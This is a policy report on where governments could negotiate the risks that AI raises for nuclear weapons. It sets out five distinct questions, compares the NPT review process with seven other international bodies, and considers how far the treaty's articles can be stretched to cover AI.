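# Where to Negotiate on AI and Nuclear Weapons: The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Other Forums

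## The nuclear questions AI raises and the bodies that could take them up

Artificial intelligence (AI) has uses across the nuclear field, from missile warning to power stations and the inspections that keep civilian material out of bombs. Governments already discuss those uses in several international bodies, which differ in membership, mandate and how they make decisions. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, use "AI" as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought, such as interpreting images or processing language.

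Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed its arsenal) and North Korea. Together they held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Almost every other state has promised under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) never to acquire nuclear weapons.

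AI raises five separate nuclear questions: (a) its use in nuclear command and control; (b) its use in conventional forces that could find or threaten nuclear forces, or that share systems with them; (c) its use in safeguards and disarmament verification; (d) its use in civilian nuclear plants; and (e) the help it could give a state or group seeking a nuclear weapon.

### The five questions

Nuclear command and control, the subject of (a), means the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order or withhold nuclear use. In an early-warning centre, for example, a machine-learning model could combine satellite detections of a launch's heat with radar detections of objects in flight, and give the officers on duty a probability that missiles are on their way. Those officers would still pass the warning up and a head of government would still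 decide, but the model's output would influence what everyone believed in the few minutes available. AI could also be used later in the process, for instance in software that drafts response options. Some allies host radars and ground stations, but the nuclear-armed states run these systems, so any change has to come from them.

Most public statements on (a) call for human control, but their wording differs. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems as well, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*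 (2025). A state that kept the launch decision in human hands but left its warning software with little supervision would satisfy India's wording but not the Assembly's.

Question (b) concerns AI in conventional forces, which can endanger nuclear forces even if no AI is used in the nuclear weapons themselves. For example, a navy might run recordings from hundreds of undersea sensors through a model trained to pick out the sound of a ballistic-missile submarine. Governments put missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. A government that believed, even wrongly, that its submarines had become easy to find might want to use their missiles early in a crisis. Question (b) also covers equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share. If one satellite network carries both conventional and nuclear orders, a fault or attack on the conventional side can disrupt the nuclear side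 as well. The states that would have to act on (b) include many without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Australia, which have capable anti-submarine forces.

Governments have begun to describe these uses to one another. The UN secretary-general received 49 submissions for a 2025 report on military AI, 31 of them from member states. According to Bruun and colleagues, the opportunities that states named included intelligence, surveillance and threat detection, and the dangers included shorter decision times, miscalculation and unintended escalation. States and other groups then met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 for an "informal exchange". *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

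Much of the older diplomacy on military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which only partly overlap with (b). Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not every such weapon relies on AI. The submarine-tracking model above falls under (b) but is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire anything.

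In (c), inspectors use AI. Under a system known as safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relying on seals, cameras, site visits and operating records. Software could pick out for an inspector the few frames of camera footage in which a container of spent fuel moved. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how analysts at the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban use machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions. To use new tools in safeguards, the IAEA and the states it inspects would have to agree on what inspectors may install and what evidence they may rely on.

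Disarmament verification would go further, because inspectors would have to confirm that a state had dismantled real warheads. A model trained on radiation readings might identify a warhead without revealing its design to the inspector, if the state agreed to the measurement and both sides trusted the software. No standing international body inspects warheads today. The General Assembly voted in 2025 to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on nuclear disarmament, with 170 votes in favour and the United States and Russia voting against, according to King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

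A civilian power station is the plainest example of (d). Its operator might feed temperature and vibration readings from a coolant pump into a model that predicts when the pump will fail. Good predictions would let engineers replace parts before they break, but staff who trust bad ones may skip a necessary check. Software that adjusted the reactor itself would raise harder safety questions than software that schedules maintenance. The operating company and the national regulator that licenses the plant would have to act first. The IAEA publishes safety standards that regulators can adopt. According to Bruun and colleagues, governments keep civilian and military AI separate within the UN, and the new 40-member scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance both deal only with non-military uses.

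The concern in (e) is that AI could help nuclear weapons spread. A government with a small nuclear programme might ask a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to help its engineers with centrifuge design, work that once required scarce specialists. Allison and Herzog argue that such models could replace some of the tacit knowledge that weapons programmes have depended on, meaning the practical know-how that manuals leave out. They also cite the more sceptical view that states often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. A would-be proliferator still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, whose production is much easier to detect than the final assembly of a bomb.

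To set out the race between concealment and detection, they define a Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t, D is the international community's ability to detect, and the index is P minus D. The two researchers start P at 20 and D at 50, which makes the index −30. They chose these values by their own judgement to reflect the detectors' present lead. P then follows an S-curve, with fast growth that later levels off, because commercial demand drives general-purpose AI forward whether or not anyone wants a bomb. D rises in steps, since governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. If the index turns positive, a secret programme becomes more likely to succeed.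 The researchers offer the index as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast. It shows why the timing of investment in detection matters, but it cannot give the odds that any particular state will get a bomb.

Acting on (e) would involve more parties than acting on the other four questions. Governments control exports of nuclear equipment and can regulate AI developers, and the developers can test their models for dangerous nuclear assistance and block it. Because terrorist groups do not sign treaties, UN Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws that keep such groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. The committee that oversees the resolution has a mandate until 2032.

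Some systems raise more than one of these questions. A warning satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear commanders raises (a) and (b). A program that searches satellite images for an undeclared enrichment plant, a task under (c), might also be able to search for mobile missile launchers if retrained.

### The NPT bargain and its membership

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear activities. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with nuclear weapons undertake to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. Diplomats call disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy the treaty's three pillars. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

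Under the treaty, a "nuclear-weapon State" is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. "Nuclear-armed states" is the wider term and covers all nine states that have nuclear weapons. Because of the cut-off date, India, which first tested in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. The same is true of Pakistan and Israel. None of the three has signed the treaty. South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons, is also outside it.

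North Korea's status under the NPT is unsettled. The country joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended that notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that the suspension was over and that it was no longer bound by the treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice with a statement of reasons, and the other parties have never settled whether North Korea's declaration was a valid withdrawal. King's College London includes it among the treaty's 191 parties and calls the withdrawal legally contested. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, mentions the withdrawal without calling it contested, but also counts 191 parties. A Japanese-led UN resolution of October 2026 says that North Korea cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State and urges it to return to the treaty, according to UA.News' *Komitet ONZ poparł rezolucję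 Japonii o rozbrojeniu nuklearnym* (2026).

### The candidate bodies in late 2026

Eight forums could take up one or more of the five questions. They include the NPT's own meetings; the P5 process, in which the five nuclear-weapon States have talked since 2009; the First Committee, which is the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee; and the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. They also include the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons for its parties; the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with other arms; and REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

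| Body | Members | Mandate | How it decides | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review process | 191 parties, counting North Korea; India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are outside | Review of the treaty's operation under all three pillars | Consensus | A final document with recommendations; none since 2010 |
| P5 process and bilateral talks | The five nuclear-weapon States, or any two governments | Confidence-building and disarmament in the P5; whatever the two sides choose in bilateral talks | Agreement of every participant | Joint statements; in US–Russian talks, also treaties |
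| First Committee | All 193 UN members | Disarmament and related questions of international security | Majority vote, then a vote in the full General Assembly | Non-binding resolutions, some of which set up meetings, reports or expert groups |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Negotiation of multilateral disarmament treaties | Consensus | Treaty texts until 1996; mainly annual reports since |
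| TPNW meetings | 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed | Implementation and review of the ban | Consensus where possible, otherwise a vote | Declarations and decisions |
| CCW | 128 parties, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea | Conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately | Consensus | Protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers |
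| REAIM | No fixed membership; governments attend alongside industry and researchers | Responsible military use of AI | No binding vote; each government chooses whether to endorse a text | Voluntary declarations |
| IAEA | About 180 states, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea | Safeguards, peaceful uses, nuclear safety and security | Majority or two-thirds votes in a 35-member Board and a General Conference | Inspections, safety standards, reports and Board resolutions |

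Consensus in these bodies means no party objects, so a single government can block a text. As MP-IDSA explains, NPT parties normally hold three annual Preparatory Committee sessions and then a four-week Review Conference, where three Main Committees take one pillar each and the conference president turns their drafts into a final document. The preparatory sessions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 all ended without agreement on substance. In May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that the parties could not agree and did not submit the draft for adoption. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed.

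The same rule shaped the outcome at the CCW in November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The parties settled on two more years of expert work, this time to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Members of the Conference on Disarmament had not even agreed on a programme of work for 2026 when King's College London published its survey that April.

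Voting bodies can act over objections. The First Committee approved 63 drafts in its 2025 session, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations. In October 2026 it passed the Japanese-led resolution by 150 votes to seven, with China and Russia against and the United States and France among 25 abstentions, according to the Jiji Press report *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Such resolutions are generally not legally binding, but they can help establish norms and prepare the ground for negotiations, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. A vote at the IAEA can have more immediate consequences for a particular state. In 2025, for example, its Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations.

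The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) held their first review conference in the week ending 4 December 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, but 46 other countries came as observers, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The final declaration calls on the nine to keep their weapons under human control and warns about AI in command and early-warning systems. The parties also agreed on a UN-managed programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests.

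Talks among the nuclear powers have no such public timetable. The P5 chair rotates, and France was due to take over from the United Kingdom in summer 2026. The five last issued a joint statement in 2022, affirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their recent meetings have focused on nuclear doctrines, each state's stated policy on when it might use the weapons. Dialogue between Washington and Moscow on strategic stability stalled after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026.

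REAIM is the youngest of the eight. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in 2023, and its third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. The same two governments sponsored the General Assembly resolution that led to the June exchange in Geneva. Every UN member had a right to take part in that exchange, unlike in the summits.

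## Why no single body can cover all of it

To deal with all five questions alone, a body would have to meet four conditions. Its members must include the states that need to act. Its mandate must cover all five questions. Its decision rule must allow it to reach decisions that governments will act on, because those that lose a vote on a non-binding resolution can ignore it. It also needs technical knowledge and a way to handle secret information.

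Secrecy matters more here than in most diplomacy. A government that told a conference exactly where its missile-warning network relies on AI would also show its rivals where to attack it. Question (e), on help for would-be proliferators, raises a similar difficulty. The AI company Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, on software that identifies potentially harmful nuclear conversations, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025). Judging which answers would help a bomb-maker requires knowing how bombs are made. The NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon States to help others make nuclear weapons, so they could hardly share such details with all 191 parties.

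The table lists one question on which each of the eight forums clearly fails the tests. Most of the forums fail on other questions too.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Decision rule | Knowledge and secrecy | A clear failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review process | Lacks India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea disputes that it belongs | All three pillars; conventional forces only at the margin | Consensus; no final document since 2010 | No technical body of its own; too many parties for secrets | (a), on membership |
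| P5 process and bilateral talks | Five states, or two | Whatever the participants accept | Agreement of every participant | Strong: governments bring their own experts and can meet in private | (c), on membership: most inspected states are absent |
| First Committee | All UN members | Disarmament and security, not power-station safety | Majority vote, but non-binding | Can request expert studies; unsuited to secrets | (d), on mandate |
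| Conference on Disarmament | All nine nuclear-armed states and 56 others | Disarmament treaties | Consensus; no treaty text since 1996 | Can convene experts; unsuited to secrets | (a), on decision rule |
| TPNW meetings | No nuclear-armed state | The nuclear ban | Can vote if consensus fails | Has scientific advisers, but no access to weapons programmes | (a), on membership |
| CCW | Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea | Conventional weapons | Consensus | Experience with autonomous weapons | (a), on mandate |
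| REAIM | Varies by summit | Military AI | Voluntary endorsement | Industry and researchers attend; unsuited to secrets | (c), on mandate |
| IAEA | Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea | Safeguards, peaceful uses, safety and security | Votes | Strong: its own inspectors and rules for confidential data | (a), on mandate |

The Conference on Disarmament looks like the best candidate for (a), nuclear command and control, except that it has trouble making decisions. It has a long-standing agenda item on new types of weapons of mass destruction, which its members take to cover new technologies. Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy found in the centre's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2023) that members had used the item only to flag risks and had made no substantial proposal for negotiations.

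The NPT has the widest nuclear mandate of the eight, but its parties have been slow to apply it to new technology. The word "technology" appeared 27 times in the draft final document of the 2022 Review Conference, but only one mention concerned the effects of emerging technologies, according to King's College London's *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*. The TPNW's parties have set up a Scientific Advisory Group, but Cleobury thought it unlikely that NPT parties would do the same.

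The IAEA passes all four tests for safeguards. It nearly passes them for civilian power stations, but national regulators still make the binding rules there. Its mandate gives it no authority over how governments command their missiles.

None of the eight bodies is a good fit for question (b) or (e). The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons would not cover the submarine-tracking model in (b), and REAIM could discuss the model but could not oblige any navy to limit it. Question (e) is hard to place because the companies that train large language models are not members of any of the eight bodies, although some can attend REAIM.

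### A worked case: human control of command systems

Suppose the next Review Conference agreed that the nuclear-weapon States would keep people in control of every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". SIPRI quotes this wording from a working paper for the 2022 conference. All five States would then have accepted a commitment that goes further than a promise about the launch order, because "informing" a decision would arguably include the software that warns of an attack.

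A commitment made under the NPT would not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Their absence matters in South Asia, for example. India has reportedly been negotiating to buy long-range early-warning radars from Russia, and some analysts believe it is developing the ability to launch on warning, or fire before incoming warheads land. SIPRI has so far found no direct link between AI and these efforts. But if India connected a machine-learning model to new radars, the NPT commitment would not apply to it, and Pakistan would have no Indian promise to invoke. The two countries fought in May 2025, and AI-generated fake videos circulated during the conflict.

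The NPT's parties cannot require anything of states outside the treaty, but the four nuclear-armed states outside it could make matching promises in other forums. India has already called for humans to take the decision on nuclear use, and Pakistan endorsed REAIM's Blueprint for Action, a voluntary text on military AI. Israel could not make such a promise in its own name without departing from its policy of never confirming that it has an arsenal.

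If the nine nuclear-armed states made a deal among themselves, the other 184 members of the UN would have no say, though a nuclear war could kill their citizens and some of them host radars that feed the warning systems. They might also want a different deal. In closed meetings, officials from states without nuclear weapons have worried that a principle of human control could make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a person ordered it. According to SIPRI, their objections led the United States to leave out a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

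A deal among nuclear-armed states would also leave out some countries whose forces can threaten nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and would not be a party, yet its AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. SIPRI adds that Japan might seek ways to disrupt an adversary's nuclear command systems if it came to doubt American protection.

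The nine nuclear-armed states have no meeting of their own, and even convening them would be hard. Israel would have to attend as a nuclear-armed state, and the other governments would have to decide whether North Korea's presence amounted to recognition of its arsenal.

### The case for one new body

One response is to create a forum without these gaps. GCSP describes the simplest option as holding every discussion of AI and arms control in one place. Cleobury writes that, in an ideal world, a new body would bring governments together with civil society and companies, review scientific developments and recommend regulation.

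The best argument for a single body is coherence. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* holds that governments can no longer understand or govern the dangers of AI and nuclear war separately. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives an example from environmental policy of how governing related problems separately can go wrong. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and it later had to be amended to fix the problem. Similarly, safeguards experts might promote satellite-image software for finding enrichment plants while military experts in another forum worried about its use against mobile missile launchers. A single body would be more likely to notice the conflict.

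A single body would also ease the strain on small foreign ministries. In 2026, a government following the subject had to cover six sets of meetings, from the REAIM summit in February to the TPNW conference that ended in December. Few small states can send someone who knows both nuclear policy and machine learning to all of them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance, despite the large number of initiatives. Adding bodies may therefore do little for the states that are already absent.

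Natorski cites a survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions, some of which borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent, including proposals for an AI agency like the IAEA. The most ambitious model is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946. It would have given an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

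The plan's failure is also a reason for doubt. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. On that reading, states have to agree on their interests before they can create an institution. SIPRI judges a dedicated AI–nuclear forum unrealistic at present, because the nuclear-armed states distrust one another and differ widely in how far they have brought AI into their forces.

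A new body would face the same four tests, and passing one could mean failing another. To attract all nine nuclear-armed states, its founders would probably have to offer each of them a veto, which would recreate the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament. If they chose majority voting instead, some of the nine would probably stay away. And if they invited every state, the nine would not share their secrets. Cihon and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules deter states from joining and wide membership tends to weaken the rules.

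Another objection to a single body is the time it could take to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. World trade talks took eight months among 19 countries in 1947, but the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over new technologies to be especially difficult when a few states have much more at stake and know much more about the technology than the rest, as with AI. A central body can also be brittle, since a single failure damages everything it oversees. If it survives but achieves nothing, it may block a better arrangement.

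The five questions may not belong together. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported participants' view that people understand the effects of nuclear use fairly well, while the risks of AI are uncertain, keep changing and extend across civilian and military life. A reactor operator's maintenance software and a submarine-tracking model have little in common beyond the underlying methods. If both were on one agenda, a dispute over submarine tracking could delay agreement on reactor maintenance.

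A body with a narrower remit is still possible. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central institution could take on only a set of closely linked issues. GCSP regards a General Assembly working group as more realistic than one in the Conference on Disarmament, and points to the UN's earlier working groups on cyber and space. A group on military AI could cover (a) and (b) together, but would leave safeguards, power stations and most of the work on proliferation to other bodies.

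### What theories of overlapping institutions predict

Political scientists have studied this kind of arrangement in trade, health and the environment. They call a set of rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow in some area a regime. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor used "regime complex" to mean several regimes that partly overlap on one issue, with none ranking above the others. They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which fell under five separate sets of international arrangements.

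They argued that negotiators in a regime complex always work within existing rules, which limit what new ones can contain. Governments look for the forum that suits them, contradictions build up at the boundaries between regimes, and states often adopt broad wording and work out its meaning later, in practice. Some of this is already happening with nuclear weapons. India's statement and resolution 80/23 set different standards of human control, and no higher authority can rule on which one applies. A new treaty would add another wording without cancelling the others.

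One of their findings fits the NPT less well. In the seed negotiations, broad talks with a public deadline usually ended in some agreement, if a vague one, because governments did not want to hold up everything else on the agenda. Specialised forums could stall when interests clashed. NPT Review Conferences are also broad and have a deadline, yet the last three ended without even a vague final document. NPT parties can evidently accept that outcome, perhaps because the treaty remains in force without one. Linking AI to the rest of the NPT agenda may therefore put less pressure on governments to agree than it would in trade talks.

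Forum shopping means choosing a forum for the result it is likely to give. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied governments that could take a trade complaint to a regional body, take it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), or not file it at all. Busch argued that they consider not only the current dispute but also where a precedent would help them later. Some want a precedent that binds all their trading partners, some want one that binds only a few, and some would rather have none.

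Diplomats reuse agreed wording, so it can serve a similar purpose to precedent in nuclear diplomacy, which has no court to set one. A state that wants a standard for everyone should prefer the General Assembly, while bilateral talks suit a state that is willing to reassure one rival but wary of a general rule. The November 2024 statement by presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is consistent with that second motive, though it may have been the only agreement the two could reach.

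Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish forum shopping from two other strategies. In regime shifting, a group of states takes an issue to another body to change the wider system of rules. In strategic inconsistency, states deliberately create a conflicting rule to give themselves more freedom to choose which one to follow. They also note that one of their contributors suspects real opportunities to choose between forums are less common than scholars imagine.

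*Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer 2009) examines the strategy in disputes over patents and other intellectual property. Developing countries that had lost ground in the WTO obtained statements on public health from bodies such as the World Health Organization, then used them to seek exceptions in the WTO's rules. Similarly, states without nuclear weapons could get language on human control adopted in the General Assembly or at a TPNW meeting and then press for it in the NPT. The strategy succeeds only if the nuclear-armed states accept the language in a body where they take part.

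In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) apply the title phrase to cases in which a dissatisfied coalition uses one international institution to challenge another, either by shifting to an existing institution (regime shifting) or by creating a rival one. A coalition can do this only if it is blocked in the original body and has an alternative outside it. In one of their examples, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not agree on strict rules for landmines, so a group of states and campaigners negotiated a ban outside it. States signed the treaty in December 1997, and it entered into force less than two years later, despite opposition from the United States, China and Russia.

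The landmine treaty is an encouraging example for autonomous weapons, but less so for (a). Each party could destroy its own mines, so the treaty had effects even without the largest military powers. States without nuclear weapons have no nuclear command systems to change. They can negotiate in another forum, but they cannot make commitments on behalf of the nuclear-armed states that stay away.

Another of Morse and Keohane's cases may be a better guide for (e). In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles but had to let it go because there was no legal basis for seizing the cargo. The United States and ten partners then set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting such shipments. By November 2012 it had more than 100 participants, though China and India had not joined. The founders had ships and intelligence, so they could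 begin without everyone's consent. Governments that host major AI developers could likewise agree on how companies should test whether their models give help with nuclear weapons, though the agreement would not cover models from countries outside the group.

Scholars disagree about whether rivalry between institutions is beneficial in the long run. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that it reduces the gains from cooperation at first, but that a coalition's willingness to accept this loss shows its resolve and can lead to a settlement later. Gehring and Faude (2014), in *A theory of emerging order within institutional complexes*, argue that competing institutions adapt to one another and eventually divide the work among themselves. Alter and Meunier are less hopeful. In their symposium, studies of election monitoring and European defence found organisations duplicating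 work and fighting over areas of responsibility, although having several election monitors also helped to get around deadlock in any one of them.

The record on military AI offers some support for the optimists. The two governments that started REAIM also took the subject to the General Assembly, where every UN member could take part. Cihon and colleagues recommend watching for this sort of coordination, and also for conflicts between rules and gaps that nobody fills. But they also note that it took decades for the many separate trade agreements to come together in the WTO.

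### Using many venues to avoid a decision

Governments can use the four tests as excuses as well as good reasons to object to a forum. A nuclear-armed state could tell NPT parties that India and Pakistan have not joined the treaty, tell the General Assembly that the subject requires secrecy, and tell the P5 that relations are too poor for new commitments. Each objection would be accurate, but together they would leave the state with no commitment anywhere, much like the governments in Busch's study that preferred to set no precedent. Cihon and colleagues describe a related tactic, in which a government satisfies critics at home by moving an issue to a body with no power.

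Powerful states are better placed to move an issue from one forum to another. They can staff every meeting and walk away from most of them, and Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful changes of forum. Alter and Meunier add that overlapping institutions make it harder to tell which one is responsible, and that when governments disagree, those governments tend to block attempts to clarify this.

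Raising AI in every available forum is not a complete answer either. GCSP advises diplomats to make the most of existing structures and see what works, which is sensible as long as the attempts do little harm. But Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that raising AI in the NPT and the P5 process could draw attention away from other nuclear problems, or that AI could become tied to old disputes and make them harder to settle.

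Observers can judge whether a state's objection to a forum is honest or evasive by checking whether it proposes another forum and then negotiates there. The same check applies to informal meetings. SIPRI sees REAIM as a place to develop ideas before more formal bodies take them up, but a government could also use its summits for years to appear active without taking anything further.

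## The case for the NPT review process

People who want AI on the NPT's agenda usually argue first that the treaty is broad. Its review meetings already cover all three pillars, so diplomats could discuss AI under any of them without a new mandate. The meetings also bring together the five nuclear-weapon States and the countries to which they owe disarmament. Brazil can ask the United States or Russia in the General Assembly how they use AI in missile warning, but at an NPT meeting it asks as a party to which they have disarmament obligations under the treaty.

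UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the 2026 Review Conference that the treaty "must grapple with the nexus between nuclear weapons and new technologies" and that humanity must never cede control over the use of nuclear weapons. Heather Williams warned in the King's College London paper on emerging technologies that the NPT risks irrelevance if its parties do not adapt.

The idea also has tactical appeal. *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues against the idea but concedes that calls to discuss AI seemed unanimous at that year's Preparatory Committee, an otherwise bitter meeting. Supporters hoped that a shared interest in reducing AI risks would get governments cooperating again.

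### How far the treaty's articles stretch

The NPT dates from 1968 and has no provision on AI or on nuclear command and control. Anyone who raises AI has to rely on articles that negotiators wrote for other purposes.

Article VI is the usual basis for raising question (a), on command and control. Its duty to negotiate binds every party and covers ending the arms race as well as disarmament. Williams describes two ways new technology could make that duty harder to fulfil. A state that falls behind in advanced conventional weapons may rely more on its nuclear weapons, as Williams thinks Russia has done. A state that fears for the survival of its nuclear forces may build better ones. Both arguments connect Article VI to (b), AI in conventional forces, at least as closely as to (a).

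Human control fits Article VI less well, because a government could keep people in charge of every launch decision and still double its arsenal. In the Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), 14 states without nuclear weapons accept that managing new technology is "not a direct implementation of article VI", although they think it can support disarmament. Their concession carries some weight because they want the NPT to deal with AI.

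The treaty's preamble is a better fit. In its first paragraph, the parties recognise the need to make every effort to avert the danger of nuclear war, and warning software that mistakes a sensor fault for an attack is clearly part of that danger. But a preamble sets out purposes and creates no separate duties, so a nuclear-weapon State could discuss AI under it for years without having to change its systems.

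AI fits most easily under Article III, which covers safeguards. The article leaves the methods to agreements between the IAEA and each state, and the treaty's preamble supports research into better instruments and techniques. In the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), 12 states wrote that the safeguards system "should evolve when necessary". They counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force and 144 applying an additional protocol.

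Article III does not cover warheads in the nuclear-weapon States. An AI model that helped inspectors confirm that a warhead had been dismantled would therefore come under Article VI, which obliges the parties to negotiate but sets up no inspection system.

Article IV, on peaceful uses, is the basis for (d), AI in civilian plants. It gives parties the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. A country building its first reactor could cite the article when asking for monitoring software or training in its use. But the article gives no guidance on safety questions, such as how thoroughly an operator should test a model that predicts pump failures, and it does not oblige a software company to share its product.

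Question (e), on help for would-be proliferators, falls mainly under Articles I and II. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to seek or receive any assistance in making nuclear weapons. A government that had its engineers get bomb-design help from a chatbot would arguably break that promise. Article I bans nuclear-weapon states from giving such help, but it leaves open whether a government "assists" by letting a private company release a capable model. The treaty's export rules are of little use here because they cover nuclear material and specially designed equipment, not general-purpose language models.

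Article VIII.3 provides for conferences to review whether the parties are realising the purposes of the preamble and the treaty's provisions. This mandate is broad enough for delegates to raise any of the five questions to some extent, but it does not let them create new legal obligations. An amendment would need the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and it would bind only the states that ratified it.

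### What the review meetings can produce

MP-IDSA traces the present cycle of review conferences and preparatory meetings to Article VIII.3 and a decision the parties took in 1995. Because much of the review process is not in the treaty, the parties could give AI its own session without an amendment. The documents the meetings produce vary a good deal in weight.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal weight | Political weight |
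|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper | A party, a group of parties or an observer state | None | Shows what its sponsors want and supplies wording for later drafts |
| National report | The reporting government | None of its own | Other parties can question it and quote it back, but nobody verifies it |
| Chair's summary | The chair of a preparatory session | None | A record of the debate that any party can disown |
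| Preparatory Committee recommendations | The parties at the session, by consensus if possible | None | Would guide the Review Conference, but parties rarely agree on any |
| Final document | The parties at the Review Conference, by consensus in practice | Disputed | High: governments still cite those of 2000 and 2010 |

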